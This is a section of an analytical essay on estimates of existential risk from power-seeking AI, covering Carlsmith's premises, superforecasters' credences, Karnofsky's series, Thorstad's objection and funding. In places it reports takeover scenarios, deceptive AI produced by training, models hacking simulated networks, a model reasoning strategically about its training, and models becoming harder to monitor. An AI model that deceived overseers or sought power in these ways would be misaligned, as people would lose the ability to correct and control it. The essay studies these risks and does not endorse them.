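Superforecasters are people with strong measured records in forecasting tournaments. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to review the six premises, and Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published their median credences in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each running total below is the product of the credences up to and including that row.

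| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running total | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Damage exceeds $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
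| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. After premise 4, the cumulative probabilities are still close, at 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Most of the disagreement comes from premise 5, where the superforecasters thought humanity would almost always recover from a trillion-dollar disaster. Combining their answers to the first three premises with Carlsmith's answers to the last three gives about 10%, twice his original estimate.

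When asked directly for the overall probability, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times the product of their medians. Critics of long chains of premises would expect this gap, although the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the individual forecasters' overall probabilities. In a separate question, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070.

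Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response. He found few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust their forecasts on questions several decades away, where they have little track record. He also regarded premise 6 as mostly a question of ethics, which is reasonable but makes little difference, because replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

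The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar divide in a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the summer of 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster finished with about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median expert. These figures cover only extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The tournament may also be weak evidence that debate can't resolve the disagreement, since one participant recalled that in their group "barely any arguing happened".

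In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

### What has happened since

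In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

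This record is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters on premise 1, which they already thought more likely than Carlsmith did. It matters less for premises 3 to 6, which concern the difficulty of alignment, how people respond to danger and what makes a future valuable. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the superforecasters' credences would multiply to only 0.3%. But the superforecasters may have had weaker machines in mind when they judged how easily humanity would recover. If so, their 5% for premise 5 is too low as well.

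Premise 1 now looks close to certain. Hacking is one of the powerful abilities on Carlsmith's list, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, one of them at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, but the task still required a long series of plans. There are signs of strategic awareness too. In October 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training would shape later models.

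Premise 2 has also become much more likely. Carlsmith doubted it mainly because narrow tools might be enough, but companies are now competing to sell general agents. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, which can send email and make purchases on their own initiative, to subscribers paying $20 a month. With premises 1 and 2 nearly certain, Carlsmith's 2021 credences for the other four imply a risk of almost 10%.

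The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Developers can usually get useful work from language models without the models trying to seize power. But tests in 2026 found that newer models were in some ways harder to monitor and contain. These results and the lack of an adequate plan for superintelligence probably justify a probability above 40% for this premise.

No AI has caused anything like the damage in premise 4, and companies have begun to respond to the danger before a disaster. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay shows that a leading company will slow down somewhat for safety, but it gives little reason to think that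 voluntary caution will be enough.

Premise 5 remains untested, because humanity hasn't had to recover from a large-scale attempt by AI to take power. Models that are better at hacking would make such an attempt harder to stop, although defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. Premise 6 is a judgment about the value of a future without human control, and nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 gives a reason to change it.

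## Holden Karnofsky's series and the effect on funding

While Ord and Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe, Karnofsky's 2021 series mostly addresses the prior question of whether AI could transform the world within the lifetimes of people now alive. He published the series on his blog, Cold Takes, and summarises it in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He considers this century so important because what people do about AI could determine what kind of civilisation exists for a very long time afterwards.

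### From automated research to a lasting outcome

Karnofsky's argument starts with economic growth. For most of history, he says, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more food. In his example, eight people have one idea each, and each idea raises the food supply by half:

8 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 205.

The supply grows from 8 units to 205, which feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. This loop ended a couple of hundred years ago when population growth levelled off. Extra resources then made people richer instead of more numerous, so new ideas no longer came faster as resources grew.

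Karnofsky imagines an AI system called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which could do everything people do to advance science and technology. Because developers could copy it, PASTA could restart the loop in which more money buys more researchers, whose ideas make more money. He says standard growth models then imply infinite productivity this century. No real economy can reach infinity, so the models must fail at some point, and they don't show how far growth would get before slow experiments or scarce materials held it back. But his argument requires only a very large acceleration. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he suggested that progress people might expect to take 100,000 years could take ten, or even one.

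Karnofsky argues that the result could last by describing "digital people", conscious software minds that someone could copy, reset or run at different speeds. They could spread across the galaxy and live without disease or poverty, but whoever controlled their virtual world could use it to hold power indefinitely. This is the most speculative part of the series, since nobody has built such a mind or knows whether software can be conscious. Karnofsky thinks other technologies could also produce a stable civilisation, so his conclusion doesn't depend entirely on digital people.

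Karnofsky expects readers to find all this too wild, and replies that the present is already wild. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be more than 10⁷⁰ times its current size, and the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to support that. Today's growth must therefore be a brief episode. That makes the era unusual, but it doesn't show that this century is the decisive one, because growth could fade slowly over the next thousand years.

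Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped Ord start the effective altruism movement, has raised a more general doubt. If humanity could last a million centuries, the chance that this one matters most should perhaps start at one in a million. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this spreads the probability too evenly. Humanity can go extinct only once, so an early decisive event prevents later ones, and early centuries deserve more weight. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which suggests a starting chance closer to 1 in 20. Even someone who gave Ord's approach only 10% weight would start at about 1 in 200. Ord admitted that his approach also has the odd implication that the most important time has almost certainly passed. Karnofsky's claim still needs good evidence about AI, but the starting odds aren't too low for evidence to overcome.

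### When AI arrives and whether it takes over

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His 2021 forecasts for its arrival were close to those in the two main sources he lists in *Where AI forecasting stands today*.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky | Survey of AI researchers | Biological anchors |
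|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | More than 10% | About 20% | More than 10% |
| 2055 | | | About 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | About 50% | |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | About 70% | About 80% |

"Biological anchors", by Cotra, compares AI with the human brain to estimate when somebody could afford to train a model large enough to be transformative. Karnofsky relied on it more than on anything else. He acknowledged that AI forecasting, unlike climate science, had no established field of experts.

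These forecasts estimate when transformative AI will arrive, not whether it will go badly. Multiplying Karnofsky's two-thirds chance by Ord's 1 in 5 chance of then losing control gives a risk of about 13% by 2100, while using Fodor's 1 in 1,000 instead gives about 0.07%. The definitions don't match exactly, but people who accept Karnofsky's dates could still disagree about the danger by a factor of 200.

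In a follow-up series, *Implications of The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky names misaligned AI "disempowering humans entirely" as a key focus. He argues on Cold Takes that AI systems wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, because they could copy themselves until they outnumbered people. Like Carlsmith, he warns that training could produce deceptive systems and that competition could lead companies to release them. He also describes ways developers might succeed, and says that with care or luck, AI could remain a reliable tool.

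In these pieces, Karnofsky explains how a takeover could happen but doesn't calculate how likely it is. His 50% figure from 2025 covers much more than takeover, so it can't be used as an estimate of takeover risk.

### From a probability to a priority

Effective altruist funders compare causes by importance (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how much additional work would help). When Open Philanthropy took up AI, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the cause had "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability".

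The probability of catastrophe directly affects only the first of these tests. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and attracts $1 billion a year in funding, while another has a 1% chance and attracts $100 million. Suppose also that raising spending on either by 1% would remove a thousandth of its risk. An extra $1 million would raise spending on the larger danger by 0.1% or on the smaller by 1%, removing 0.001 percentage points of risk in either case. A funder should therefore be indifferent between them.

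This helps explain why Ord saw little practical difference between a 2% risk from AI and his own estimate of 10%. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that someone could put total existential risk at only 1% and still find the case for reducing it "really strong". He expects governments to neglect such risks because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefits with everyone else. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so its citizens receive about 1% of the benefit to people alive today, and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born.

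Karnofsky was less comfortable with very small probabilities. He said in the interview that even a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century might justify much of Open Philanthropy's work, but he wasn't sure. He relied instead on the chance being high. He was also cautious about tractability, because many actions could make matters better or worse. He urged readers to do things that were good on almost any view and prepare for better opportunities, rather than rush to "do something".

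### Thorstad's objection

It seems natural that a higher risk would make it more valuable to reduce. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model of Ord's to show that this needn't be true. In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is:

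*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* for the century itself and then faces the same prospects again. Surviving is therefore worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the benefit is:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The starting risk cancels out when people halve this century's risk, whether it begins at Ord's total of 1 in 6 or at 1 in 100.

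| | Risk of 1/6 | Risk of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving this century | 6*v* | 100*v* |
| Increase in the chance of survival | 1/12 | 1/200 |
| Benefit | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* |

The higher risk gives people more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. If they remove one percentage point of risk instead of half the risk, a higher starting risk makes their work less valuable. The work is worth 0.06*v* at a risk of 1 in 6 and *v* at a risk of 1 in 100.

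The model also implies that even eliminating this century's risk completely would be worth only one more century like this one. Thorstad points out that a project that cuts the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. This threatens the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more important than global health.

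Ord had reached the same result and included the model in an appendix to *The Precipice*, but he doesn't think the risk will stay constant. He told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity could survive only "a handful of centuries" at the present level, so either it will fail or it will learn to keep the risk low. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, surviving this century is worth 10,000*v*. A higher risk now then makes reducing it more valuable, as most people would expect. Halving a risk of 1 in 6 is worth about 833*v*, and halving a risk of 1 in 100 is worth 50*v*.

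Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety would rescue the argument, but he doubts this will happen. With a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 1 in 10,000 afterwards, he finds that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160*v* if the danger lasts two centuries, 3*v* if it lasts twenty, and only 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty.

Ord hopes humanity will become wiser. He notes that concern for animals and the environment became part of ordinary morality within a generation. Arden Koehler objected that factory farming and climate change had got worse anyway. Thorstad finds the appeal to wisdom too vague, and argues that even uniting all countries would make governments care at most about twenty times more, far less than the argument requires. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord thinks those pose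 very little of the risk.

Thorstad mentions the possibility that AI itself makes the world safe only in a footnote. That is a serious gap for anyone who accepts Karnofsky's argument, since the stable civilisation Karnofsky describes could end the dangerous period. Thorstad could reasonably reply that nobody has shown that AI would do this, but the case for reducing risk doesn't require confidence that it will. One commenter in the EA Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that a fair chance of reaching lasting safety is enough.

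The arithmetic supports the commenter. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 1 in 6, surviving this century is worth about 1,005*v*. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 84*v*, compared with 0.5*v* in the simple model. A sceptic would have to put the chance of lasting safety well below 1 in 1,000 to make it irrelevant. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against people who cite a high risk without arguing that it will later fall. The chance of lasting safety can affect the value of reducing the risk far more than whether today's risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 100.

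### Whether the figures moved money

Open Philanthropy decided to fund work on AI years before Ord, Carlsmith and Karnofsky published their arguments in 2020 and 2021, so their estimates can't explain that decision. Open Philanthropy lists a 2015 report on AI as a possible cause. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year and a bigger "bet" than any other cause, though not necessarily in the amount of money. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

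By Karnofsky's account, Open Philanthropy's grants created the need for the estimates. He said in an interview that the organisation was "making really big decisions" based on a belief that nobody had written down in one place. The reasoning was scattered across conversations, whiteboards and documents, so sceptics had nothing definite to criticise. Open Philanthropy started its "worldview investigations" to put the main claims into technical reports, including those by Carlsmith and Cotra. Outsiders found these reports hard to read and fit together, so Karnofsky wrote the series.

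A funder that investigates its beliefs after acting on them is tempted to confirm them. Publishing the reasoning at least gave critics a chance to find mistakes, and two funders also offered money to people who found them.

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and some of their colleagues, announced a prize in September 2022. Its staff put the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. They offered $500,000 for an argument that moved their estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. These thresholds suggest how large a disagreement they considered important. The comparable estimates from Ord (20%) and Carlsmith (originally 8%), which assume that advanced AI is possible, fall between 7% and 35%, so an argument that moved the staff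 to either figure would not have won a prize. Fodor would have won the larger prize if he had persuaded them of his 0.1% estimate. FTX collapsed that November, before the fund had awarded the money.

Open Philanthropy ran its own AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* was one of the six winners. The contests are good evidence that funders thought the probabilities could affect their decisions, but much weaker evidence that any particular estimate affected them, since a funder can reward a good argument without changing its budget.

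Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown greatly. Its public AI safety grants came to about $400 million in 2025, out of roughly $1 billion it gave to all causes, and its AI safety spending could reach about $1 billion in 2026. By comparison, GiveWell directed $397 million from all its donors in 2025. Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for opportunities that GiveWell recommends in 2026, less than a fifth of the projected AI total. The $175 million doesn't include the global health grants Coefficient Giving makes itself. GiveWell described this amount as an increase, so the growth in AI grants hasn't simply come out of that commitment.

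The estimates may have helped to persuade donors and attract staff, but AI also improved dramatically over the same years, which would have made the cause look more urgent anyway. The timing shows only that the estimates didn't start the spending. They matter more now that funding has grown. When few people funded AI safety, a risk of 2% and a risk of 10% could both justify the next grant. With hundreds of millions of dollars already going to the field each year, neglectedness is a weaker reason to give, and a fivefold difference in risk could decide whether the next grant should go to AI or elsewhere.

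### What specialists wanted to fund in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed planned attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median respondent also gave even odds of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Karnofsky had given even odds of transformative AI by 2060.

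The organisers then asked whether the field should spend more or less on various problems, using a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Misaligned AI takeover, the main subject of Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates, averaged −0.14. Carlsmith's estimate excludes AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize permanent power. This problem averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to spend more on it.

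These answers are compatible with a high estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. The question was about changes to current spending, so respondents could consider misaligned AI the greater danger and still think human takeover was more neglected. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices.

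Critics on the EA Forum objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and had circulated essays by prominent members of the community that called for more attention to human takeover. The attendees' answers could then simply repeat the essays. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This partly answers the complaint about the essays but not the one about the guest list. Somebody who thinks AI poses little danger is unlikely to become a leader in existential risk or to attend such a summit, so the 25% is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. The answers about spending are more informative, because people who have built careers around these risks might be expected to ask for more money for the best-known one, and on average they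 didn't.
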